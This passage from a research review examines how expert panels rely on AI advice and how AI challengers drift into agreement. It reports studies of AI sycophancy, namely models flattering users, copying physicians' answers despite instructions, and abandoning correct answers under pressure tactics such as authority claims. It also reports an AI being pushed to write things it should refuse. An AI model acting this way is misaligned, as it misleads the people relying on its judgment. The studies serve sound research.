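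The way the model chose the problems probably made it look more overconfident than it is. It kept only conjectures that it rated at 50% or more, and such a list will include many that it overrated. Predicting one's own success is also a different task from judging someone else's claim.

The estimates were still useful for ranking. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given a probability of at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. If a panel found the same pattern in its own field, it could use the AI to decide which claims to re-examine first and base the probabilities on how often such claims had come true.

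## When do experts ignore an AI that disagrees with them?

Experts are sometimes right to reject an AI's advice. Suppose a physician and an AI disagree on a question with two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated. If the physician is 90% sure, and is right nine times in ten when she is that sure, the odds that her answer is correct are 9 to 1. An AI that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Dividing 9 by 4 gives odds of 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance that she is right, so she should keep her answer but be much less sure of it. If she is right only 70% of the time when she feels 90% sure, her real odds are 2.3 to 1, and the same division leaves her answer with a 37% chance, so she should switch. In general, she should switch when the AI's accuracy is higher than her own true chance of being right, which an overconfident expert overestimates.

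Researchers call rejecting correct advice under-reliance and accepting wrong advice over-reliance. Some under-reliance is unavoidable, because even a sensible expert will occasionally overrule an AI that is right. Closed-minded experts reject the AI's right and wrong answers alike, whereas discerning ones reject mostly its mistakes. An experimenter can tell them apart by checking how often they were right when they overruled the AI.

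### Quiz teams with two AI advisers

The most detailed evidence on skilled teams comes from a quiz tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, organised for 23 experienced players. The players formed nine teams and played 24 matches with the help of 16 AI agents, which they knew only by nicknames. Each team picked two agents before a match. On the questions that tested how teams use advice, play went as follows:

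1. The players conferred and agreed on an answer without the AI.
2. They saw an answer, a confidence score and a short explanation from each of their two agents.
3. They talked again and gave a final answer, the only one that scored points.

Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, so the teams did not ignore AI in general. A randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time, and a team that always picked the better of its two agents' answers would have been right 77.6% of the time.

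Gor and colleagues report under-reliance of 3.9% and over-reliance of 1.7%. In 998 cases, the team began with a wrong answer and at least one agent supplied the right one. The team kept its wrong answer in about 39 of these, which is the under-reliance figure. In 666 cases, the team began with the right answer, and it gave that answer up for a wrong one about 11 times, which is the over-reliance figure. The two groups add up to more than 1,440, which Gor and colleagues do not explain. The under-reliance figure leaves out teams that switched from their own wrong answer to an agent's wrong answer.

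The low average hides large differences between situations:

| Team wrong, at least one agent right | Cases | Team kept its wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 998 | 3.9% |
| Team unsure | 820 | 1.1% |
| Team confident | 178 | 16.9% |
| Neither agent gave the team's wrong answer | 967 | 2.0% |
| One agent gave the team's wrong answer | 31 | 64.5% |
| One agent gave the team's wrong answer, and team confident | 21 | 81.0% |

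In most of the 998 cases the team was unsure, so it had little to defend. The 178 cases in which it was confident are closer to an overconfident panel, and in those it ignored a correct agent about one time in six. It did so far more often when one agent repeated the team's mistake and the other contradicted it. This happened only 31 times but led to about 20 of the 39 failures.

Gor and colleagues see confirmation bias when a team keeps an answer that one AI agent supports and another disputes. That may be too harsh, because the team cannot tell whether it is wrong, and it is usually right. In 604 cases, the team was right and at least one agent agreed with it. The two agents gave the same answer in at most 421 of these, so they split in at least 183. In another 31 cases, they split and the opposing agent was right. The team was right in 183 of these 214 split cases, or 86%, so keeping its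 answer was a good policy. The players had to give a single answer, so we don't know whether they also became less confident. A panel that states probabilities could keep its conclusion and lower its confidence to about 86%, and it would be closed-minded only if it stayed at 99%.

If an organisation consults two AIs and one agrees with the expert panel, the panel may therefore ignore the other's challenge. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants behaved similarly when one of three AIs agreed with them.

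### What helped teams choose between answers

The agents' confidence scores were a poor guide to which agent was right. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different people had built the agents, so a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. Gor and colleagues conclude that confidence was close to useless for settling disagreements, since teams that chose by it were right only 52% to 55% of the time. The conclusion is plausible, but an observer had to infer from recordings why each team chose as it did, and only about 11 choices are attributed to confidence in the more detailed count, which is very weak evidence.

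Explanations seem to have helped more. Teams dropped wrong answers 12% more often when an agent's explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, one agent agreed with the players' answer with 95% confidence, and the other proposed a different answer with 80%. Teams usually kept their answer in this situation, but these players read both explanations, found the second agent's citation more convincing, and switched to the right answer. However, the explanations were not randomly assigned, so agents that cited clues may have had better answers or easier questions.

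A good-looking explanation could also mislead players. They tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated the question's wording, although these features did little to predict whether the answer was right. Signs that the agent had understood the question predicted correctness much better, but players gave them little weight. Citing evidence was the only leading feature that both attracted players and predicted correct answers.

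In another part of the game, agents could answer by themselves, but a wrong answer penalized the team, and teams could mute an agent for the rest of the match. One team did so after its agent answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question whose answer was Christ. Muting helped eight of the nine teams. Teams usually muted agents later than would have been best. When they muted too early, they did so by about ten questions on average, which suggests that a few bad answers were enough to make them give up on a useful agent.

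The players had two advantages over most expert panels. They soon found out whether an answer was right, and over the rounds they became much better at picking the correct agent when the two agents disagreed. They also had no published conclusion or earlier decision to protect. Whether stronger teams listened less to the agents is unclear. Gor and colleagues describe them as particularly prone to keeping a wrong answer that an agent had confirmed, but report that a team's skill at answering did not predict its skill at using AI.

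The agents used older models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and the question writers wrote the questions to be hard for AI. A current model would probably be right more often, so a confident team would lose more by ignoring it.

### Were the professors right to resist?

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 clinicians at a hospital in Seoul to diagnose 100 images of the ear. Three months later, the clinicians diagnosed the same images again with an AI's diagnosis on the screen, but no confidence score or explanation. The AI got the main diagnosis right on 95 of the 100 images. Without the AI's help, the three otology professors (specialists in ear disease) were right 78.7% of the time, and the junior residents 54.4%.

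The table covers the cases where a clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The last row is calculated from the published figures.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the AI | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Right after accepting | 48 of 50 | 152 of 157 | 179 of 188 |
| Right after rejecting | 11 of 26 | 14 of 30 | 8 of 48 |
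| Would have been right by accepting those too | 13 to 15 of 26 | 10 to 16 of 30 | 32 to 40 of 48 |

The professors rejected about a third of the AI's conflicting diagnoses, and they were right in fewer than half of those cases, compared with 96% of the cases in which they accepted the AI's diagnosis. This difference doesn't show that they were too stubborn, because the two sets of images differ. That depends on whether they would have been right more often in the rejected cases if they had accepted the AI's answer.

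The AI made five errors, so the three professors saw 15 wrong diagnoses between them. They correctly overruled 11 and wrongly accepted 2. In 15 cases, the professors overruled the AI and were wrong themselves. At most two of those cases involved AI errors, so the AI was right in at least 13. Accepting every AI diagnosis would have given the professors a net gain of only two to four correct diagnoses out of 76. They rejected most of the AI's mistakes, as experts should if their resistance is justified. The junior residents lost 24 to 32 correct answers by rejecting the AI's diagnoses, although they rejected only a fifth of them and so look more open-minded. A high acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of how well experts use an AI.

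The professors still finished at 89.7%, well below the AI's 95%. Most of the gap came from images on which their first diagnosis had agreed with the AI's. In 14 such cases they gave a wrong answer at the second reading, and in at least 12 of those the AI's answer on the screen was correct. Yi and colleagues attribute such reversals to ordinary variation between readings. Perhaps the professors barely looked at the AI's answer when an image seemed easy, since clinicians spent a median of three seconds per image.

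The study had only three professors, so one unusual person could have produced much of this pattern. The choice of images may also make resistance look worse than it would in a clinic, because Yi and colleagues kept only images on which two specialists had independently agreed. This removed the ambiguous cases in which a professor has the best reason to trust her own judgment.

Other specialists have been less able to justify rejecting an AI's advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) report that endoscopists gave a wrong diagnosis despite correct AI advice in about 16% of cases, and that some could give no reason except that the AI "did not feel right".

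### Professionals who discount algorithms

In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and that this made their estimates less accurate. An NSI summary of a talk by Logg identifies them as national security professionals. They work in the same field as the overconfident officials surveyed at the defence colleges, so a natural explanation is that they too overestimated their own accuracy.

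Professionals may trust themselves more than any adviser, so the finding does not show that they dislike algorithms in particular. Lay people's preference for algorithmic advice also weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's, and Minson's pairs discounted other people's estimates.

In one large field experiment, experts seem to have ignored an algorithm altogether. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, and the researchers randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models supplied it. The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, about two points apart on average. For these applicants, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw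 the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This result doesn't clearly show that the officers ignored the score. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so 0.42 percentage points is a relative increase of about a tenth, and the margin of error allows for an increase of about a quarter. The officers may have ignored the score, or they may have used it while allowing for small errors. Because the two models were about equally accurate, a gap between their scores was mostly noise, and a good judge would not let it decide an application. Admissions decisions also have no correct answers for testing whether the officers' judgment was better than the model's. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, so the officers were not rejecting a challenge to a view they had already stated.

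### Accusations and the cost of being wrong

People may resist an AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 373 members of the public judged whether written accounts, for example of a car accident, were true. Beside each account they saw a fictitious AI's verdict on a scale from certain lie to certain truth. The experimenters told some participants that the AI was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate, and made its verdicts match the stated accuracy.

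The more confidently the AI called an account a lie, the further participants' own ratings were from its verdict. The measure would produce much of this pattern even if confident accusations did not repel people. Someone who ignored the AI and always answered at the middle of the scale would be 5 points away from a hesitant verdict and 45 points away from a nearly certain one. Participants did pay some attention to the AI, since those with the accurate version separated truth from lies far better than those with the inaccurate one.

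People who used the accurate AI did worse than it did alone. Given one true account and one false one, the AI would rate the true one as more truthful about 90% of the time, and its users about 76% of the time. Users who believed they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to depart from its judgments more. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people hesitate to call someone a liar because a false accusation does harm.

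Experts' hesitation to act on an AI's estimate is a good reason to demand strong evidence before acting, but it doesn't justify misstating a probability. If an AI gives a project a 40% chance of failure, a safety board might reasonably refuse to cancel the project on that basis, but it would be wrong to keep telling others that the chance is 5%. Experts may resist a calibration challenger less if its role is limited to correcting their stated probabilities.

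### An AI that sometimes stays silent

Experts may tire of constant advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. The AI advised about half of them on every decision. For the rest, it withheld advice on two of the middle four decisions and displayed "No advice available." In both groups, it recommended a different option from the participant's on the last two decisions. Each decision had two good options, so the AI could always disagree and still give sound advice.

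| Share accepting the AI's advice on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own expertise highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Only the difference in the first row is large, and it depended on how expert people thought they were. Their actual initial accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention. Abstention seems to have kept acceptance from falling rather than persuaded more people to accept the advice. Among self-rated experts whose first choice was wrong, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session when the AI always advised, but rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%, when it sometimes abstained.

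Participants had read that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help, but it withheld advice at random. Its silences were therefore uninformative, unlike a selective red team's choice of targets, yet they made the self-rated experts more receptive.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort, because self-rated experts found the task less tiring when the AI sometimes abstained. But they estimate that this explains only 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points of difference. Another possible cause is that the AI that always gave advice sometimes told people to swap one good option for another, which may have annoyed those who knew their choice was sound. They found no sign that people who met more disagreement accepted less advice, but only 115 participants counted as experts, too few to rule this out. These experts didn't need professional qualifications,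 so the result may not apply to a medical board.

### Experts who accept too much

Experts can also defer to an AI when they should not. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. The AI improved their estimates overall. But in about 7% of the AI-assisted judgments, an expert whose first estimate was on the right side of an important clinical threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction.

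As in the quiz, the denominator matters. The 7% is a share of all AI-assisted judgments, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among cases in which the AI was wrong and the expert had first been right. But the AI may not have caused every reversal. In the ear study, clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, and in 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with their first answer.

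More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. This reluctance makes experts harder to correct but also offers some protection against bad advice, so a challenger that weakens it will do harm if its own record is poor. Time pressure made the pathologists rely more on the AI. They did not give up correct judgments more often, but when they did, the resulting errors were larger. A panel that consults its AI challenger in the last minutes of a meeting may therefore accept objections that it would have correctly rejected with more time.

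## Can an AI challenger end up agreeing with the group it should test?

Some pathologists gave up a correct judgment because an AI disagreed. An AI can also give way to the experts, and a panel may not notice because the AI's text is still fluent and well argued. An AI can end up agreeing with the panel in three ways. It may see the panel's answer before forming its own and stay close to it. It may object, then back down when the experts push back. Or the people who run it may choose an agreeable AI, or configure it to be agreeable, because users prefer that.

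An AI challenger can end up agreeing with the group because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users beyond what the evidence warrants. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, and raters sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one.

### When the AI sees the experts' answer first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose one and proposed next steps. In one group, a customised version of GPT-4 analysed each case first. In the other, physicians answered first, using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI for a second opinion.

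Both arrangements helped. Physicians scored an average of 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it went first. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. By either figure, physicians with the AI did no better than the AI alone.

The second opinion was less independent than Everett and colleagues had intended. They had told the AI to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but judging from the transcripts, it apparently had not. They therefore compared 58 cases, 29 from each group. The AI's list of five diagnoses included all three that a physician had given for the same case 3% of the time when the AI had not seen any physician's answers, and 48% of the time when it had. For next steps, the figures were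 24% and 52%.

Everett and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the transcripts, and the sample is small. But the difference for diagnoses is 1 case against 14, which is very unlikely to be chance. This difference doesn't prove that the AI dropped better ideas, because a list of five can include the physician's three and two more. Still, unaided physicians scored well below the AI, so the AI was moving towards the weaker source. Physicians whose AI went first also scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI's loss of independence may explain part of that gap, although Everett and colleagues also suspect that physicians are easier to persuade before they commit to an answer.

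Nearly all the physicians in both groups said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident. For those who answered first, some of that confidence presumably came from seeing the AI repeat their own diagnoses.

A simple calculation shows how much copying can mislead a panel. Suppose a panel is right about 70% of its yes-or-no claims, and an AI is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the panel's. Compare an AI that always judges independently with one that repeats the panel's answer half the time, whether or not the panel is right:

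| | Independent AI | AI that copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the panel's wrong claims that it disputes | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that the panel is right when the AI agrees | 90% | 78% |
| Chance that the panel is right when the AI disagrees | 37% | 37% |

The copying AI raises half as many objections as before, though each is just as informative. Its agreement is much less informative, so a panel that mistakes it for an independent judge will be 90% sure of claims that have a 78% chance of being true.

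### Backing down when experts push back

Older models readily changed their answers when challenged. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "are you sure?" It also cites 2025 work by Sun and colleagues, who found that models overstate their confidence in a first answer and then overreact when someone contradicts it. A challenger that behaved this way would press a panel too hard at first and then concede too much when the panel disagreed.

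Newer models hold their position better. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, ran scripted conversations with 60 models from 13 vendors. In each, a user tried to make the model give up a correct fact, write something it should refuse or applaud a costly plan, by insisting, begging, flattering or expressing grief. Models that ranked higher on a public capability index gave way less often (rank correlation −0.64 to −0.69). In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed only 4% to 11% of answers. These figures are not strictly comparable with those of 2024 because the questions and models differ, but they are consistent with Parikh's trend.

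An expert panel will usually do more than ask whether the AI is sure. When users in the same 2026 experiments asserted something false, models changed 15% to 34% of their answers, and 13% to 27.5% of judgments went from right to wrong, depending on the model. Even OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, switched from right to wrong in 18% of trials.

The kind of pressure also affects how easily an AI gives in. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that repeating a challenge was the least effective tactic against all three models tested. Claims of authority worked best on the GPT model, with sycophancy rates of 39% and 48% on two sets of questions, roughly double the rate for any other tactic. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle images as well as text, and found that authority worked better than social pressure at first,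 but social pressure worked better when the user kept pushing. A panel of senior specialists can apply both, since its members have credentials and outnumber the AI.

*SPINE* (2026), a test of long conversations, found that models resisted unethical requests better than false factual assumptions. The paper's explanation is that safety training penalises models for endorsing stereotypes, but no equivalent training teaches them to maintain a correct factual claim when a user keeps disputing it. An overconfident panel's mistakes are mostly factual, so they are the kind of error that this training would least help a challenger resist.

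Training against one kind of sycophancy doesn't necessarily fix another. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes a method that made models 15 to 17 percentage points less likely to repeat an answer the user had suggested, but at most 4 points less likely to back down after a follow-up question. A developer could therefore largely stop an AI from copying the panel's first answer, but the AI might still back down in the discussion afterwards.

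These experiments mostly measure whether a model resists users who are wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would score well. It would still be a poor challenger, because experts are sometimes right, as the otology professors were when they overruled most of the AI's mistakes. A better test would mix sound objections with unsound ones and score how well the model told them apart.

### When most of the panel starts out wrong

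The closest experiment to a challenger facing a mistaken majority used panels of AI models. In Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated which of two statements about a scientific or technological development was true. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Panels of three or seven AI judges read the debate, answered separately, discussed the question for three rounds and answered again.

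The researchers used written instructions to give each judge a general belief about the topic, either true or false. One false belief was that supersonic aircraft had never existed. This let the researchers create panels where a one-vote majority started with the false belief. The table shows how often individual judges on those panels were right.

| Panel with a mistaken majority | Right before discussion | Right after discussion |
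|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 34.2% | 31.3% |
| Seven copies of one model | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 53.3% | 56.9% |

On three-judge panels that used only one model, Claude Sonnet 4, the judges' average confidence rose from 79.5 to 81.6 out of 100 during discussion, while their accuracy fell. If we read those ratings as percentages, overconfidence grew from 45 to 50 percentage points.

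In three-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4, judges tended to join the majority. Across all panels, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. An organisation that requires its AI challenger to sign a joint conclusion may therefore lose the objection it wanted.

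Judges in the minority did not reliably keep a correct answer. On three-judge panels without a consensus rule, minority judges who were right switched to the wrong answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time, though this difference could be due to chance. On seven-judge panels with mixed models, the pattern reversed: 11.1% of those who were right switched, compared with 27.8% of those who were wrong. The judges on the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the mix of models may not account for all of the improvement.

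An AI on a human panel might behave differently. Carro and colleagues instructed the judges to argue from their assigned belief but to revise it if they met strong reasons, so some judges may have changed their answers because of how the model handles conflicting instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 is also well behind current models. And none of the judges had to contradict a person, which may be harder for a model trained to please people.

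In the same study, 80 people questioned a single AI that had to defend one of the two statements, whether or not it was true. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Another 92 people read a debate between two AIs. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% and their confidence from 58 to 68. If we again read the ratings as percentages, overconfidence grew from 6 to 25 points with the single advocate and shrank from 17 to 10 points with the debate. A challenger that has come to agree with the panel is effectively a single advocate for a view the panel already holds.

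### Why organisations may choose an agreeable AI

AI models are usually agreeable by default. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a 2025 preprint of this work, Cheng and colleagues reported that people rated sycophantic answers as about 9% better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. They warn that this gives developers little reason to reduce sycophancy.

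An organisation could instruct its AI to be more independent, but users may like the result less. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. Two others were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and a baseline had no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, the objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6% and the most sycophantic with 8.7%. On ordinary questions without this pressure, all four were about equally accurate.

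Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each use one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On average, participants rated the objective version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. They also found it less respectful, although it was instructed to be respectful. We can't tell whether participants disliked the disagreement or the way the AI expressed it, because the instructions changed both.

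Participants' confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the baseline. The overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). Confidence rose on average across all the discussions, and the average change did not differ reliably between versions. Because the questions had no correct answers, it is unclear whether the drops in confidence improved anyone's calibration. Even so, the version that most often lowered confidence was also the one that people trusted less than the baseline, much as Chiang's most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest.

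People also choose agreeable AI when they can compare the alternatives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version of GPT-4o. When asked, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to call its advice objective. Members of a medical board might choose differently, because they don't consult a challenger to feel understood.

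People do not always prefer agreement. Naveed and Fain's participants did not rate either sycophantic version above the baseline. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that people rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. They also tested 102 other models. Every one gave more arguments for the user's view than against it, but they found no trend towards more sycophancy after 2024. The main commercial risk for a calibration challenger is probably that organisations will leave the model's default behaviour unchanged.

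### A sycophantic AI that made people less extreme

Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment is the best evidence that a sycophantic AI can still moderate people's views. They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each person ten of 30 decision tasks, including forecasting a company's earnings, investing money and sharing $3 with a stranger. For each task:

1. Participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger "a substantial amount" or "little or nothing".
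2. They either went straight to the decision or first discussed it for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or an extra-sycophantic one. Both chatbots used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.
3. They made their decision and said how certain they were that it was the best one.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it tended to agree and flatter in all 30 tasks. If participants had taken this at face value, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% expected participants to move apart in this way.

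The ordinary chatbot brought the two sides closer together. Without a chatbot, their average decisions were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The effect was similar on objective and subjective tasks, and on moral and non-moral ones. The extra-sycophantic chatbot, which gave 77% of its considerations in support of the participant's side, left the gap about the same as without any AI. Sycophancy therefore pushed people apart, but some other effect of the ordinary chatbot outweighed it.

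Conlon and Schwardmann think the other force was information. On tasks with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. Convergence was greater when the chatbot mentioned more facts or more arguments against the participant's leaning. People may also discount flattery they expect, as they might with a friend who always approves. This would fit the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others. The evidence on these mechanisms is mostly correlational.

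Participants also became more confident in their decisions, both on subjective tasks and on tasks with correct answers. Their confidence in the side they first leaned towards did not reliably increase. Since accuracy improved too, some of the extra confidence was justified, but the experiment does not show how much.

For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. They warned that people's preference for sycophantic AI, and their failure to notice the sycophancy, could create echo chambers. The overconfidence they found included overplacement, because sycophantic chatbots led people to see themselves as better than average, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

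The two results conflict less than they seem to. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in Rathje's experiments, and that the shifts came from models explicitly told to be sycophantic or the opposite. Their own extra-sycophantic chatbot also pushed people towards their first leanings, compared with the ordinary one. The remaining difference may come from the subject matter, because polarised political issues are more tied to people's identity than most of the 30 tasks are. An expert defending a published position could resemble Rathje's participants more than Conlon and Schwardmann's.

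Repeated conversations might do more harm than a single one. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief. The AI affirms a hunch, the user proposes a bolder version, and the AI affirms that too. A three-minute chat would hardly reveal such a spiral, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of one in a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal problems with an AI every other day. Users of the sycophantic AI did not grow more certain over time, were no more certain than users of the neutral AI, and did not come to rate themselves further above average. However, the AI forgot each conversation, and participants could change topic. A panel that discusses one conclusion for months with an AI that remembers every meeting would give a spiral more chance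 to develop.

### What convergence means for a unanimous panel

An overconfident panel may have nobody on the other side, so the separate results for the two leanings are more useful here than the finding that people who disagree converge. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people who leaned towards the higher option moved down by 0.11 standard deviations, and those who leaned towards the lower option moved up by 0.10. Each participant decided alone, so these shifts didn't require contact with someone who leaned the other way. If every member of a panel leaned the same way and consulted such an AI separately, the panel's average should move slightly away from that leaning.

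The movement would be small. If experts' estimates of a probability had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a shift of 0.11 standard deviations would take a unanimous panel from 90% to about 88%. A panel whose 90% claims come true 70% of the time would need to move 20 points to be calibrated, about ten times as far. With the extra-sycophantic chatbot, the shift among people who leaned towards the higher option was only 0.01, which would leave the panel at about 90%.

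Even that may be optimistic. In most of the 30 tasks, participants split fairly evenly between the two leanings, so the AI usually had a reasonable case to mention on each side. A panel may be unanimous because the evidence is strong, in which case moving it would be a mistake, or because its members share an error that the AI has learned from the same sources and so can't correct. The panel members would also talk to one another afterwards, which could undo a two-point shift.

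On a panel with a lone dissenter, the AI would move the majority a little towards the dissenter and the dissenter about as far towards the majority, shrinking their disagreement by about a fifth before the meeting began. This is a drawback because Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's team found that disagreement at the start helps a group discover what it has missed. If the members also became more confident in their decisions, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did, the dissenter might find the others harder to persuade.

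## Which behaviours make an AI challenger effective and trustworthy?

How far an AI drifts toward a committee's view depends partly on the order in which people and the AI reveal their estimates, which the committee can easily control. The IDEA protocol, which involves no AI, is a good model. In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017), participants researched geopolitical questions, predicted the outcomes and discussed their thinking. They then gave a second probability, privately and anonymously, and the organisers combined these mathematically. The method performed well. According to *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, the discussion made the estimates only modestly less independent, and gains in group accuracy made up for this.

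### A protocol with an AI challenger

The table adds an AI to that sequence. "Tested" means that researchers have tried the step with people and measured accuracy or calibration, and "inferred" means that only related results support it. Researchers have not tested the sequence as a whole.

| Step | Status | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Each member privately records a probability | Tested, mixed results | Part of Hanea's protocol; writing first made pairs more accurate in one set of experiments, but similar preparation did not reliably help in another |
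| 2. The AI makes its estimate without seeing the members' | Inferred | GPT-4 repeated physicians' diagnoses far more often after seeing them |
| 3. The AI states its probability | Tested on individuals | AI forecasts have improved accuracy, but not reliably calibration |
| 4. The AI gives the record of similar cases | Inferred | An hour of training in probability reduced forecasters' overconfidence |
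| 5. The AI names the fact that would most change its estimate | Untested | Listing unknowns helped people who did it themselves |
| 6. The group answers the AI's strongest objection in writing | Untested | Devil's advocates have improved decisions, but without this requirement |
| 7. Members privately record a second probability, and an organiser combines them | Tested | Part of Hanea's protocol |
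| 8. Someone outside the group scores every estimate once the outcome is known | Inferred | Tournament teams that regularly saw their scores were fairly well calibrated |

Members need to write down their first figure before they see the AI's, because seeing the AI's figure will move theirs towards it, whether or not it is accurate. When Rosbach and colleagues modelled the pathologists' AI-assisted estimates, raising the AI's figure by 10 points raised the expert's final figure by about 4.4 points. This happened both when the AI's suggestion would have improved the expert's own estimate and when it would have worsened it.

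Experts' initial confidence ratings also help show where they are likely to resist a challenge. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds that a person would adopt the AI's conflicting answer by about 42%. Those data came from only 27 people, but the direction of the effect is unsurprising.

### One claim before a risk committee

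Suppose a water company's risk committee has to judge the claim "The new billing system will serve every customer by 1 July." The five members privately write 95%, 90%, 90%, 85% and 70%, so the median is 90%.

The AI has read the project file and the company's records but not these figures. Of the company's last 20 software projects, 11 met the date set at this stage, which gives odds of 11 to 9, or 1.22. Testing is on schedule, which the AI estimates is twice as likely in a project that will finish on time as in one that will finish late, so the odds rise to 2.44. But nobody has rehearsed the full transfer of customer records. The AI estimates that this is 0.6 times as likely in a project that will finish on time, which lowers the odds to 1.47, a probability of about 60%.

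It then posts one short message to the whole committee with its 60% estimate, the record of 11 out of 20, and its strongest objection, which is the missing rehearsal. It adds that a successful rehearsal would raise its estimate to about 88%. The multipliers are guesses, but members can see and dispute them.

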